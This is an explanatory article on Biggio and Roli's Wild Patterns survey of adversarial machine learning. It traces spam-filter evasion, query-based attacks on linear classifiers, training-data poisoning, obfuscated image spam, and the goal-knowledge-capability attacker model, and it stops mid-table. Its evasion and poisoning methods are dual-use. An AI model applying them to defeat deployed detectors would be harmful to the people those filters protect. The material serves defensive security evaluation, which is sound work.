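# The Attacker Model in Biggio and Roli's Wild Patterns Survey and Tutorials

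## What are the Wild Patterns survey and tutorials?

"Wild Patterns" is the title that Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli of the University of Cagliari in Sardinia gave to a survey article and a series of tutorials and talks on the security of machine learning. These mostly cover classifiers, which are programs trained on examples to sort inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Wild patterns, which deep learning researchers call adversarial examples, are inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make a classifier get them wrong. Biggio and Roli teach engineers to describe what the attacker wants, knows and can change before computing attacks.

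### The authors and the documents

Roli moved from Genoa to Cagliari in 1995 and founded the Pattern Recognition and Applications Laboratory there, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025). He has been a professor in Genoa since 2021 and holds a second post in Cagliari. Biggio earned all his degrees in Cagliari and became a full professor there in 2024. His home page, *Battista Biggio*, lists spam filtering, malware detection, web security and biometric recognition as the fields in which he first attacked learned models. In 2015 they co-founded Pluribus One, a company that builds computer security products with machine learning.

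The tutorials began before the survey. Roli gave one called "Adversarial Machine Learning" in Hong Kong in October 2015, and a four-hour one called "Adversarial Pattern Recognition" at the International Conference on Pattern Recognition (ICPR) in Cancún on 4 December 2016. The abstract of the Cancún session, IAPR's *Adversarial Pattern Recognition*, lists the fundamentals of the field, the design cycle of a classifier that faces an adversary, techniques for measuring and improving its performance under attack, and applications to biometrics and spam filtering, but does not mention deep networks.

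Biggio and Roli posted the survey online in December 2017, and the journal *Pattern Recognition* published it in 2018. It won the journal's best paper award for 2021. The half-day tutorial of the same name took place in Toronto on the morning of 15 October 2018, the day before the main programme of the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security opened there. In the tutorial's abstract, Biggio and Roli kept the four purposes of the Cancún session almost word for word, but they addressed the security community, opened with deep neural networks, and added object recognition in images and malware detection to the applications.

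Biggio has continued to give the talk. One set of slides comes from a winter school on quantitative systems biology in Trieste. The latest is from a keynote on 20 October 2025 at RAID, a conference on computer attacks and intrusions, on Australia's Gold Coast. By then, Biggio (2025) had changed the subtitle of *Wild Patterns* from ten years to twenty, and the last part of the talk covered language models and AI agents.

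### What the survey set out to do

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) wanted to "connect the dots" between two bodies of work that had developed separately. The older one dates from 2004 and concerns spam filters and malware detectors, most of them simple by today's standards. The newer one took off in 2014, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep networks for object recognition misclassify photographs after changes too small for a person to notice. Biggio and Roli call the belief that the field began in 2014 the primary misconception of the newer literature, and they argue that researchers on deep networks had been rediscovering things that researchers on spam and malware already knew.

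This is partly a dispute about credit, but it also matters in practice. If a spam filter and an image recogniser fail for the same reason, the habits security engineers developed for testing the filter also apply to the recogniser. The survey covers only supervised learning, where every training example comes with its correct answer, and refers readers to other work for attacks on other kinds of learning.

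Three "golden rules" organize the survey. *Know your adversary* means writing down the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. *Be proactive* means simulating attacks on one's own system before putting it into service. *Protect yourself* covers the defences. The mottoes for the first two rules come from Sun Tzu's *The Art of War*. In the Trieste slides, Biggio took the motto for the third from the boxing film *Million Dollar Baby*. This order makes sense because nobody can judge a defence without first saying whom it should stop.

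### How a classifier works

A *classifier* is a function f that assigns a class, or label, to every *feature vector* x, the list of numbers that represents an input. Software has to turn an email into this list before the classifier can process it. In a spam filter, each number might be 1 if a certain word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. For a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image of a handwritten digit, the vector can hold the 784 brightness values.

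Biggio, in *Wild Patterns*, uses the well-known filter SpamAssassin as an example in the Trieste slides. Each word has a weight, "buy" 1.0 and "viagra" 5.0, and the filter adds up the weights of the words it finds. "Buy Viagra!" scores 6.0. The threshold is 5.0, so the message counts as spam. This is a *linear* decision function:

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The w's are the weights and b is minus the threshold, here −5. The classifier labels the message spam if g(x) is positive and legitimate ("ham" to spam researchers) if it is negative. With two features, the boundary between the classes, where g(x) = 0, is a straight line. With more features, it is the flat equivalent in more dimensions.

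A straight line cannot capture some distinctions. Suppose that very short and very long messages are both suspicious, while those of medium length are fine. A single weight on length can make the score rise or fall as length increases, but not both. A *nonlinear* decision function can do both because its boundary can bend, or even close around a region, but a table of weights no longer shows what each feature does.

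A learning algorithm finds the weights from *training data*, a collection of examples with known labels. It measures error with a *loss*. If y = +1 for spam and y = −1 for legitimate mail, a common choice is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·g(x)). A spam message with g = 1 has a loss of 0, one with g = 0.2 has a loss of 0.8, and a badly misclassified one with g = −4 has a loss of 5. The algorithm chooses weights that make the total loss on the training data small, usually adding a regularization term that penalizes large weights. Engineers then evaluate the result on *test data*, labelled examples that were not used in training, such as a month of mail set aside for testing a spam filter.

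Both learning and attacking rely on the *gradient*, which lists, for each input of a function, how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly. It points in the direction of steepest increase. For the linear filter, the gradient of g with respect to the message is the list of weights, so adding "viagra" raises the score by 5 whatever else the message contains. For a nonlinear function, the gradient varies from point to point and has to be computed. The training algorithm holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights using the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, while an attacker on a finished classifier holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input using the gradient of g with respect to the input.

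A *norm* measures how much an input has changed as a single number. Suppose that one pixel gets brighter by 3 units and another by 4. The ℓ₁ norm adds the changes and gives 7. The ℓ₂ norm is the straight-line distance and gives 5. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, 4. The choice of norm affects what an attack looks like. Biggio and Roli explain that limiting the ℓ₂ or ℓ∞ norm normally leads to slight changes in all the pixels, which look like a faint blur, while limiting the ℓ₁ norm leads to large changes in a few pixels, which look like grains of salt and pepper. In a spam filter that marks each word as present (1) or absent (0), the ℓ₁ norm is the number of words that the spammer has added or removed.

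Two kinds of classifier recur in the experiments. A *support vector machine* (SVM) in its linear form picks, among all the lines that separate two groups of points, the one with the widest empty strip on either side. The training points that touch the edge of the strip, or lie inside it or on the wrong side, are the support vectors, and they alone determine the line. To get a curved boundary, the SVM compares a new input x with each support vector xᵢ through a similarity function k, the kernel:

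g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

Here αᵢ is a positive weight that training assigns to the support vector, and yᵢ is its label. A popular kernel is the radial basis function (RBF), k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²). It equals 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. So a file that closely resembles several known malicious files gets a high score. The gradient of this kernel is −2γ k(x, xᵢ)(x − xᵢ). To lower the score, an attacker therefore moves towards nearby legitimate examples and away from nearby malicious ones. Distant examples have little effect.

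A *neural network* passes the input through layers of simple units. In the small network on Biggio's slides, each hidden unit forms a weighted sum of the features and squashes it to a value δₖ between 0 and 1. The output unit does the same with the hidden units' values. In a digit recogniser one hidden unit might respond to a vertical stroke and another to a loop. The slope of the output with respect to feature f follows from the chain rule of calculus:

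∂g/∂x_f = g(1 − g) Σₖ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖf

Here vₖf is the weight from feature f to hidden unit k, and wₖ is the weight from that unit to the output. Each term multiplies the slopes along one path from the feature to the output, and the sum adds the terms for all the paths. A deep network has many more layers, but the same rule applies layer by layer, and standard software applies it automatically.

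### Two assumptions that an attacker breaks

Nothing so far involves an opponent, and for decades few people in pattern recognition needed to think of one. In Trieste Biggio showed the oldest survey of machine learning that he had read, from 1966. Popular applications in those years were sorting bank cheques, recognising objects in aerial photographs, and finding the tracks of particles in bubble chambers. Particles do not change course to mislead a physicist's software. (Aerial photographs are a less comfortable case, given that armies camouflage things.)

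The slides show the classical method as a pipeline, using printed character recognition as the example. A source produces raw data, such as a page of text, and a scanner measures it, adding some noise. Software then extracts a feature vector, and a learning algorithm uses many such vectors to produce a classifier. Biggio points out two implicit assumptions. The first is that the source of the data does not depend on the classifier, so a printed "e" has the same shape whether or not a machine will read it. The second is that the noise, such as smudges and specks, is random.

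In statistical terms, the training and test data are independent draws from the same distribution. This is why a test result can predict later performance. If a filter sorts 99% of the test mail correctly, its owner can expect about 99% on next month's mail, provided it comes from the same distribution.

In the SpamAssassin example, the words "conference" and "meeting" have weights of −2.0 and −3.0 because they are typical of legitimate mail. A spammer who writes "Buy Viagra! conference meeting" lowers the score from 6.0 to 1.0, and the message gets through the filter. Either word alone would have been enough. The spammer chose these words for their effect on the classifier, so the source of the data depends on the classifier. The noise isn't random either, because the spammer adds it where it does the most damage.

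Biggio concludes that adversarial tasks are "a mission impossible for the classical model". That is a bit strong, as filters with ordinary training catch a great deal of spam. But the example does give reason to doubt that a filter that is accurate on old mail will be accurate on new mail. Accuracy can also drop without an attacker, for instance when a company starts selling abroad and its customers write in another language, but a spammer deliberately looks for the filter's weak spots.

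The distinction between random and malicious noise is older than machine learning security, and Biggio borrows it from communication theory. Claude Shannon modeled a noisy channel with probabilities, so that each symbol has some chance of arriving wrong and very many errors at once are unlikely. Richard Hamming's model treats the channel as an adversary that can corrupt any symbols, up to a fixed number.

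A simple code shows the difference between random and adversarial errors. Suppose a sender transmits every bit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote. The vote is wrong only if at least two of the three copies flip, which happens about 3 times in 10,000 if each copy flips at random with a probability of 1%. Hamming's model has no such error rate, because an adversary can always make the vote wrong if allowed to flip two copies and never can if allowed only one.

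The spam filter behaves in the same way. Adding random dictionary words would seldom get the Viagra advertisement past the filter, so a test with random additions would make it look robust. But a spammer who knows the weights can get past it by adding one word. Testing against random noise measures how the classifier does on average, while testing against an adversary measures how much change it can withstand. The second measurement is meaningful only if the adversary's power is also limited. A spammer free to rewrite the whole message could send a genuine conference invitation, which would get past any filter but would no longer advertise the product.

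## How did spam filtering lead to a model of the attacker?

In the SpamAssassin example, the spammer got "Buy Viagra!" past the filter by adding the words "conference" and "meeting". The example leaves out how the spammer learned the filter's weights and how many words can be added before the advertisement becomes ineffective.

Biggio's slides give a second example, an advertisement for shares that opens with "Start 2007 with a bang!" Five of its words give it a score of 6, and the filter treats any score above 0 as spam. The spammer writes "St4rt" and "b4ng", which the filter does not recognise, and adds "campus", which has a weight of −4. These three changes lower the score to −1. Two would have been enough, because adding "campus" and "university" (−3) takes off 7 points. Misspellings make an advertisement look less trustworthy, so a spammer has good reason to change as little as possible.

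### Spam filtering as a game

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues expressed this search mathematically by describing classification as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Classifier gains utility from correct decisions and loses it through mistakes. Adversary gains utility when a malicious input is classified as innocent, but loses some for every feature it changes. It cannot change innocent inputs.

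Their classifier is *naive Bayes*, then the usual choice for spam. It counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and it treats the words as independent. A word that occurs in 4% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail is four times as common in spam, so it adds the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4, to a message's score. A word that is rarer in spam than in legitimate mail lowers the score, because the logarithm of a ratio below 1 is negative. Naive Bayes, like SpamAssassin, therefore adds up weights and compares the sum with a threshold.

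Let gap(x) be the distance between the score of message x and the threshold. For each feature i and each value v that the spammer could give it, let Wᵢᵥ be the cost of the change and Lᵢᵥ the amount by which it lowers the score. The cheapest disguise is then the solution of an integer program, an optimization problem whose unknowns have to be whole numbers:

minimize Σᵢ Σᵥ Wᵢᵥ δᵢᵥ

subject to Σᵢ Σᵥ Lᵢᵥ δᵢᵥ ≥ gap(x), with Σᵥ δᵢᵥ ≤ 1 for every i and every δᵢᵥ either 0 or 1

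Here δᵢᵥ is 1 if the spammer makes the change and 0 if not. The spammer picks the set of changes with the lowest total cost that closes the gap, with at most one change per feature. In the share advertisement the gap is 6, and if every change costs 1, the solution is to add "campus" and "university". The general problem is NP-hard, but Dalvi and colleagues found that they could solve it to any desired precision by rounding the scores and working through the features one at a time. A spammer who can only add words, all at the same cost, adds the most innocent ones first. If even the lowest-cost set of changes costs more than a delivered message is worth, the spammer sends the message unchanged.

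The designer of the filter can run the same program. An ordinary naive Bayes filter uses the probability that a spammer *writes* a given message x′. Dalvi and colleagues replaced it with the probability that a spammer *sends* x′, which includes all the messages that an optimal spammer would have turned into x′:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over all x with A(x) = x′

A(x) is the message that the spammer sends in place of x. There are too many possible originals to check them all, but the disguise that takes the least effort has no unnecessary changes, so undoing any one of them must push the message back over the spam threshold. This rules out most of the possible originals, and the adversary-aware filter took less than 5 milliseconds per message.

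The main test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Blocking a legitimate message carried ten times the penalty of missing a spam message. Without an attack, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the adversary-aware filter missed 93. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

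The adversary-aware filter also blocked fewer legitimate messages, none instead of two in the word-adding test. An optimal spammer seldom sends anything that looks like undisguised spam, so the filter treats a message that does as more likely to be legitimate. But some spammers don't disguise their messages, and Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) pointed out in *The security of machine learning* that the adversary-aware filter then lets through some messages that the ordinary one would have caught.

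The good results therefore depend on assuming that both players know each other's costs and utilities, that the spammer knows the filter's weights but believes the filter takes no account of spammers, and that nobody has tampered with the training data. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for more rounds, retraining the filter after each one, the game never settled, and the filter's utility alternated between two values. Once spammers use a good word, the retrained filter stops counting it as good, so they drop it, and the next retraining makes it count as good again. Dalvi and colleagues proved that an equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, exists when every change is either impossible or has the same fixed cost, but they left the general case open.

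### A spammer who has to experiment

Few spammers have a copy of the weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and replaced it with something a spammer can actually do, which is to open an account behind the filter, send messages to it and see which ones arrive. Their attacker knows which features the filter uses and starts with one message that it blocks and one that it accepts. The attacker also has an ideal message z, the best sales pitch, and pays for every departure from it:

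a(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ |xᵢ − zᵢ|

The penalty cᵢ may differ from feature to feature, since deleting the product's name hurts the spammer more than deleting "hello". The attacker only needs to find a message that passes the filter with a total penalty close to the lowest possible, which doesn't require reconstructing the whole filter. Lowd and Meek asked how many test messages, or queries, this takes. They counted an attack as efficient if the number of queries is at most polynomial in the number of features and in the length of the numbers that describe the filter and the two starting messages. Trying every combination of n words would take 2ⁿ queries, which is infeasible even for a hundred words.

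For linear classifiers with continuous features, Lowd and Meek proved that an efficient attacker can come within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest cost, however small ε is. The attacker starts with a blocked message and changes its features one by one to match an accepted message. The feature whose change flips the filter's verdict must have a nonzero weight. The attacker adjusts this feature by repeated halving until the message lies almost exactly on the boundary, then moves the message a known distance away. From there, the attacker varies each of the other features in turn and measures how far it has to move before the verdict changes; the shorter the distance, the larger the weight. The attacker then returns to the message it would ideally send and changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Because the filter and the costs are both linear, changing a second feature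 could only raise the cost.

Words are either present or absent, so an attacker cannot adjust them gradually in this way. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete. But if every change counts equally, an attacker can efficiently find a disguise that uses at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts with a message the filter accepts and treats it as the ideal spam message with many changes made to it. The attacker undoes every unnecessary change, then looks for pairs of changes that a single new one can replace. When neither step works any more, the message is within the bound. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, its strongest change would do more to get the message accepted than the two weakest changes in the current message combined, and the attacker would already have made the swap.

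To test the method, Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. One used naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, another way of learning the weights. The filters had almost 290,000 features, but the attacker could use only a list of English words. Each row of the table gives the medians of 1,000 runs, excluding those that failed.

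| Words available to the attacker | Filter | Words changed | Cost relative to the minimum | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most frequent | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 most frequent | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 at random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 |
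| 1,000 at random | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 |

The worst disguise took 50% more word changes than the minimum, while the theorem allows up to 100% more. The attack failed in 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy, because the attacker never found a first word that changed the verdict. Lowd and Meek expected that a spammer who could also change the subject line or start from other messages would overcome this problem.

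The number of queries looks like a bigger problem. Somebody who sends 261,000 test messages to one account will probably attract attention. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) argued in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that with hundreds of thousands of features, even a polynomial number of queries may be too many for a real attacker. They added that a spammer can only send actual emails, and it may be hard to write one with exactly the feature vector the algorithm calls for. But a spammer doesn't need a nearly optimal message and can stop at the first one that passes the filter and still sells. The theorems show that hiding the weights of a linear filter isn't enough to protect it, but they don't establish how hard evasion is in practice.

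Lowd and Meek ended their paper with Sun Tzu's sentence about knowing the enemy and knowing yourself, which Biggio and Roli later used as the motto for their first rule.

### The Berkeley taxonomy

The spammers in these two papers differ in what they know, but both alter the messages they send to a filter that has already been trained. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley asked what else an attacker could do to a system that learns. Their running example was an intrusion detection system, which watches network traffic and separates normal events from break-ins. They classified attacks along three axes.

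*Influence* describes what the attacker can reach. A causative attack changes the training data. In an exploratory attack, the attacker leaves the training alone and looks for mistakes the finished classifier already makes, for instance by probing it. Later researchers mostly call these attacks poisoning and evasion.

*Security violation* describes the damage. In an integrity violation, the classifier accepts malicious inputs as normal. In an availability violation, the classifier makes so many errors that the system becomes unusable, and its owner may well switch it off.

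*Specificity* ranges from targeted attacks, which focus on one or a few inputs, to indiscriminate attacks, which succeed if they cause any error of the right kind.

With two options on each axis, there are eight kinds of attack. In the 2010 article, Barreno and colleagues illustrated them with spam:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative** | Send harmless messages with the words of a planned advertisement, so that the filter learns to accept it | Send spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block normal mail |
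| **Exploratory** | Replace telltale words with less common synonyms | Send spam in the victim's name, so that bounced messages and angry replies bury the inbox |

Each box has a targeted and an indiscriminate version, depending on whether the attacker cares about a particular message or victim. The causative integrity attack is the least obvious. Suppose a spammer plans to write "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", which sounds like advice to a shopper. A filter that only records which words occur cannot distinguish the two messages, so if the recipient marks the advice as legitimate, the filter learns that the advertisement is legitimate too.

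Barreno and colleagues noted that the known attacks by real spammers on working filters were mostly exploratory integrity attacks, which had already been studied extensively. The taxonomy drew their attention to categories with fewer examples. One was causative availability. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues carried out an attack of this kind, making the filter SpamBayes useless by controlling only 1% of its training messages. The exploratory availability category still had almost no examples. Barreno and colleagues suspected that an attacker who wants to shut down a service but has no access to the training data will find easier ways than attacking the classifier.

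The axes also fit into a game like the one in *Adversarial Classification*. Influence determines the moves. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, and the attacker then chooses how to alter the test data or, in a causative attack, the training data as well. The other two axes determine which errors are worst for the defender. Dalvi and colleagues had to assume that the training data were clean, but an engineer using the axes could decide case by case whether to assume this.

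A taxonomy sorts attacks but does not measure them. It puts a spammer who adds one word in the same category as a spammer who adds twenty, although a filter may stop one and not the other. Barreno and colleagues discussed what attackers know and how much training data they control, but did not make either an axis of their taxonomy.

Huang and colleagues, a group that overlapped with the Berkeley one, added privacy as a third kind of violation, in which the attacker uses the classifier's responses to infer confidential information, such as whose data was used in training. They also split the attacker's knowledge into what the attacker knows about the learning algorithm, the features and the data. For each part, the designer has to judge what can realistically stay secret. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic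 expectations of secrecy. Huang and colleagues advised designers to assume that the attacker knows the algorithm. It is more reasonable to expect the data to stay private, though a spammer still knows what language the victim reads and which words are common in it. They also warned that a model in which the attacker knows everything may be too pessimistic.

Huang and colleagues proposed two models of the attacker's capability. In the *insertion* model, the attacker can add a limited number of data points and choose their contents freely. This suits spam, because a spammer can write any message but can get only so many into the training data. In the *alteration* model, the attacker can change any or all of the data points, but only to a limited extent.

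Huang and colleagues illustrated alteration with a detector that learns the normal volume of traffic on the 54 links of a backbone network. An attacker who wants to hide a later flood of traffic can add junk traffic while the detector is learning, but cannot remove other people's traffic or exceed the capacity of a link. They simulated attackers with different amounts of knowledge. One attacker saw only the traffic at the point of entry. By raising average traffic on the links by 10%, this attacker increased the share of floods that escaped detection from 3.67% to 28%. These results can be interpreted only alongside the assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and capability, so Biggio and Roli made both explicit when they extended the taxonomy into their own attacker model.

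### Image spam

While the Berkeley group was classifying attacks, Roli's group in Cagliari was dealing with one. Spammers had begun to put their text into attached pictures, which most mail programs display automatically, and to fill the message body with meaningless words, so filters that analysed text found nothing suspicious. Biggio dates the trick to 2004 on the slides and to 2005 in the survey. It spread quickly. Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006), in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, found attached images in 4% of the spam they received between October 2004 and August 2005, and in 25% between April and August 2006.

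Their answer was optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts a picture of text into text. They passed the extracted words to the same kind of classifier that analyses the body of a message. To save computing time, a mail server could run OCR only when faster checks had failed to classify a message. The group released a SpamAssassin plug-in called Bayes OCR, which, according to Biggio, worked well for a while.

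Fumera and colleagues wrote that spammers would probably try to defeat OCR by placing text on uneven backgrounds, or by distorting it as in CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. But they had seen no such images yet and judged the problem "not of immediate concern". By the time the journal published the article in December 2006, spammers were already obscuring the text in their images.

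In *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images* (2007), Biggio, Fumera and colleagues measured how much such images weakened the filter. They took 1,779 spam messages that they had received between July 2006 and February 2007 and replaced the images with their own, using three techniques copied from real spam. The first gave the letters and the background random colours, the second shifted the letters up and down over random shapes, and the third cut through the letters with lines in the background colour. The researchers could set the strength of each technique from 0% to 100%, where 100% was the strongest setting at which people could still read the text.

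They tested a simple OCR plug-in that adds 3 points to a message's score if it finds a word from a list of keywords. Without obfuscation, it recognised every image. With obfuscation at full strength, it recognised none of the images with random colours or cut letters, and about 66% of those with shifted letters. Testing at several strengths showed that random colours worked even at low settings, while cuts had little effect until the setting passed 80%.

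The complete SpamAssassin filter held up much better. In its best configuration, it still caught 75% to 90% of the messages when the OCR plug-in failed, because other rules, such as checks against lists of known spam sources, added enough points to pass the threshold of 5. On images that spammers had actually sent, the filter caught 80.8% without the plug-in and 86.8% with it. The attack on the plug-in succeeded, but most of the spam still did not reach the inbox, so a designer who tested only the plug-in would overestimate the danger.

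In a newsletter article for the International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR), the group then proposed looking for the clutter in an image instead of the message behind it. *Image Spam Filtering by Content Obscuring Detection* (2007) presented a detector based on this idea. *Image spam filtering using textual and visual information* (Fumera, Roli and Biggio, 2007) reported first results with features that respond to broken characters and to specks that interfere with characters. The group released the new detector as another SpamAssassin plug-in, Image Cerberus.

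Spammers could then be caught either way, since OCR easily reads clean text and obscured text is itself a sign of spam. A fraudulent message that claims to come from a bank can obscure its text even less, because it has to look respectable. Image spam later declined, but Biggio and Roli do not claim that the detectors caused the decline, and spammers moved on to other tricks.

### Reactive and proactive security

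Biggio and Roli use this story to explain a *reactive* arms race. The attacker studies the defence and devises an attack, the designer studies the attack and devises a countermeasure, and the cycle repeats. The designer is always late because each countermeasure is a response to the previous attack. In the *proactive* version, which their second golden rule calls for, the designer plays both roles in advance. The designer describes a plausible attacker, simulates the attack, measures the harm, builds a countermeasure if the harm justifies one, and then starts again.

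The Cagliari group's experience suggests that predicting an attack is not enough. In 2006 they had already named the trick that would defeat OCR. They could have generated images with uneven backgrounds then and run much the same experiment that they ran a year later, which would have shown them how little obfuscation it takes. Simulating an attack lets researchers measure the detection rate, which is much harder to ignore than a vague worry about the future.

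But designers can only simulate attacks they think of. Neither the integer program of Dalvi and colleagues nor the queries of Lowd and Meek could have produced image spam, because both search among the features the filter already uses, and a picture of text contains none of the words that a text filter counts. To anticipate image spam, a designer would have had to consider how a spammer could change the email itself, not just its feature vector.

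## How does the model describe an attacker?

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017), first published in a journal in April 2014, lists what designers should decide about an attacker before simulating one. Researchers had already simulated many attacks by then, but mostly with methods made for one application and one classifier, which an engineer with a different system could not reuse. The survey uses a slightly revised version of the paper's attacker model.

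The model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Biggio and colleagues also assume that the attacker is rational, and so chooses, from the changes they can make, the one they expect to best serve their goal. With this assumption, a designer who has described the goal, knowledge and capability can calculate which change the attacker would make.

### Goal

The survey divides the attacker's goal into three parts. The *security violation* can be of integrity, availability or privacy, a distinction taken from the Berkeley group. *Attack specificity*, also from Berkeley, is whether the attack targets particular samples, usually those of one user or one protected service, or is indiscriminate. Biggio and Roli added *error specificity*, which the 2014 paper did not have. An error-specific attacker needs the classifier to choose a particular wrong class, while an error-generic attacker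 accepts any wrong class.

A spam filter can misclassify a spam message in only one way, so error specificity makes no difference there. It matters for a robot that has to tell cups, sponges, dishes and detergent apart. Making one family's robot mistake detergent for a cup would be a targeted, error-specific attack. Making every robot of that model misidentify detergent, no matter what they mistake it for, would be an indiscriminate, error-generic attack. The other two combinations are also possible, since whose robot fails doesn't depend on what it mistakes the detergent for.

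Many researchers on deep networks use one pair of words for both distinctions. In 2016, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues called an attack on a deep network targeted if it aimed at a chosen wrong class and indiscriminate if it did not. Biggio and Roli did not adopt this usage because the two words had meant something else in the security literature for ten years. But Biggio has not always kept to the older meaning, and used a plot titled "Targeted evasion" to illustrate error-specific evasion in the Trieste slides.

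The designer also has to express the goal as a quantity that the attacker tries to maximize or minimize. For an indiscriminate integrity violation, Biggio and colleagues suggest the fraction of malicious samples that the classifier accepts. For a targeted privacy violation, such as reconstructing one person's fingerprint from a biometric system's answers, the attacker might minimize the number of queries needed.

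### Knowledge

The survey writes the attacker's knowledge as a list of four components:

θ = (D, X, f, w)

D is the training data and X is the set of features. The learning algorithm, including the function it minimizes during training, is f, and the trained parameters, such as the weights of a spam filter, are w. The 2014 paper had a fifth component, the feedback the attacker gets from the classifier. In the survey, feedback is instead a way to make up for not knowing the other four. A hat over a symbol means the attacker has only an estimate or a substitute.

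| Case | θ | Example: what a spammer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | (D, X, f, w) | Everything, including the weight of each word |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) | Which words count and that the filter is a linear SVM, but not its weights or training mail |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) | Which words count, but not how the filter learns |
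| "Zero knowledge" | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | That the program filters spam, and roughly what it looks at |

Perfect knowledge is the worst case for the defender. Biggio and Roli say that attacks with perfect knowledge give empirical upper bounds on the damage. These bounds are empirical rather than guaranteed because the search for the best attack may fail. Biggio pointed out in the 2025 keynote that a failed attack does not prove that no successful attack exists.

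With *surrogate data*, the spammer collects mail from a source similar to that of the filter's training data and, if possible, labels it by running it through the filter. The spammer then trains the same kind of classifier on this mail, computes an attack on that classifier, and tries the result on the real filter. With a *surrogate learner*, the spammer follows the same steps but also has to guess the algorithm. This case also covers attackers who know the algorithm but cannot easily attack it. For example, a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, has no useful gradient, so an attacker may train a smoother model and attack that instead.

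Several research groups had reported attacks that needed only the classifier's responses to queries and practically no knowledge of its features, algorithm or training data. Biggio and Roli argue that such attackers still know quite a lot. They know what the classifier is for, and they need some idea of which changes could affect it. For example, some malware detectors run a program and monitor its behaviour. Adding code that never runs has no effect on such a detector, so an attacker has to know, or find out, that it monitors behaviour. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows that the features are pixels. If the classifier distinguishes between animals, its training data must have been pictures of those animals.

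This background knowledge is easy to overlook. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (Kumar and Mehta, 2017) describes Lowd and Meek's spammer as starting with no knowledge of the classifier, although that spammer knows which features the filter uses and already has one message that gets through. Biggio and Roli are right that "zero" is the wrong word for this attacker's knowledge, but they do not show how much an attacker gains from knowing what kind of data a classifier uses.

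### Capability

One of the two parts of capability is *influence*, an axis of the Berkeley taxonomy. A causative attacker can change both the training data and the test data, while an exploratory attacker can change only the test data.

The other part is the set of permitted changes. If D_c is the collection of samples that the attacker starts with, Φ(D_c) contains every version of them that the attacker could produce. The contents of this set depend on the application. Malware must still do harm after the change, so its author can insert instructions that never run but cannot delete the ones that do the damage. If a detector counts instructions, the counts can therefore go up but not down. An email must remain readable. An attacker who contributes to the training data usually controls only a small fraction of it.

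Biggio and colleagues give a more detailed list in the 2014 paper. They tell the designer to state how many samples of each class the attacker controls, which features the attacker can change and by how much, and whether the attack alters the class proportions, for example by adding malicious samples to the training data. Some features are correlated, so the attacker cannot change them separately.

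Φ is a set of samples, such as emails, and need not be limited to feature vectors, so it can include image spam. In practice, designers often translate Φ into limits on the features, which makes the attack easier to compute, but limits on word counts would exclude image spam. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives only high-level guidelines because it isn't made for any particular application.

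### The attack as an optimization problem

Goal, knowledge and capability each supply one part of the general attack problem:

D_c* ∈ arg max A(D_c′, θ), over all D_c′ in Φ(D_c)

D_c′ is a modified version of the attack samples, and θ is what the attacker knows. The number A measures how well D_c′ serves the attacker's goal, judged by θ. "Arg max" means the version or versions for which A is largest, so D_c* is the best attack the attacker can make.

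Evasion and poisoning are both cases of this problem. In evasion, D_c can be a single message, and A can be the filter's confidence that the message is legitimate. In poisoning, D_c is a set of training samples, and A can be the classifier's error after training on them. Poisoning takes much more computation because each evaluation of A involves training a classifier.

An attacker with limited knowledge solves the same problem with estimates in place of the true θ. The solution is the best attack on the surrogate, which may not be the best attack on the real classifier.

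### The spammer, one field at a time

Biggio and colleagues specified every part of the model for a spammer who adds good words and misspells bad ones, much like the one with the share advertisement. Error specificity comes from the later survey.

| Field | Entry for the spammer |
|---|---|
| Security violation | Integrity: spam gets through while the filter otherwise works normally |
| Attack specificity | Indiscriminate: as much spam as possible should get through |
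| Error specificity | None: "legitimate" is the only wrong class |
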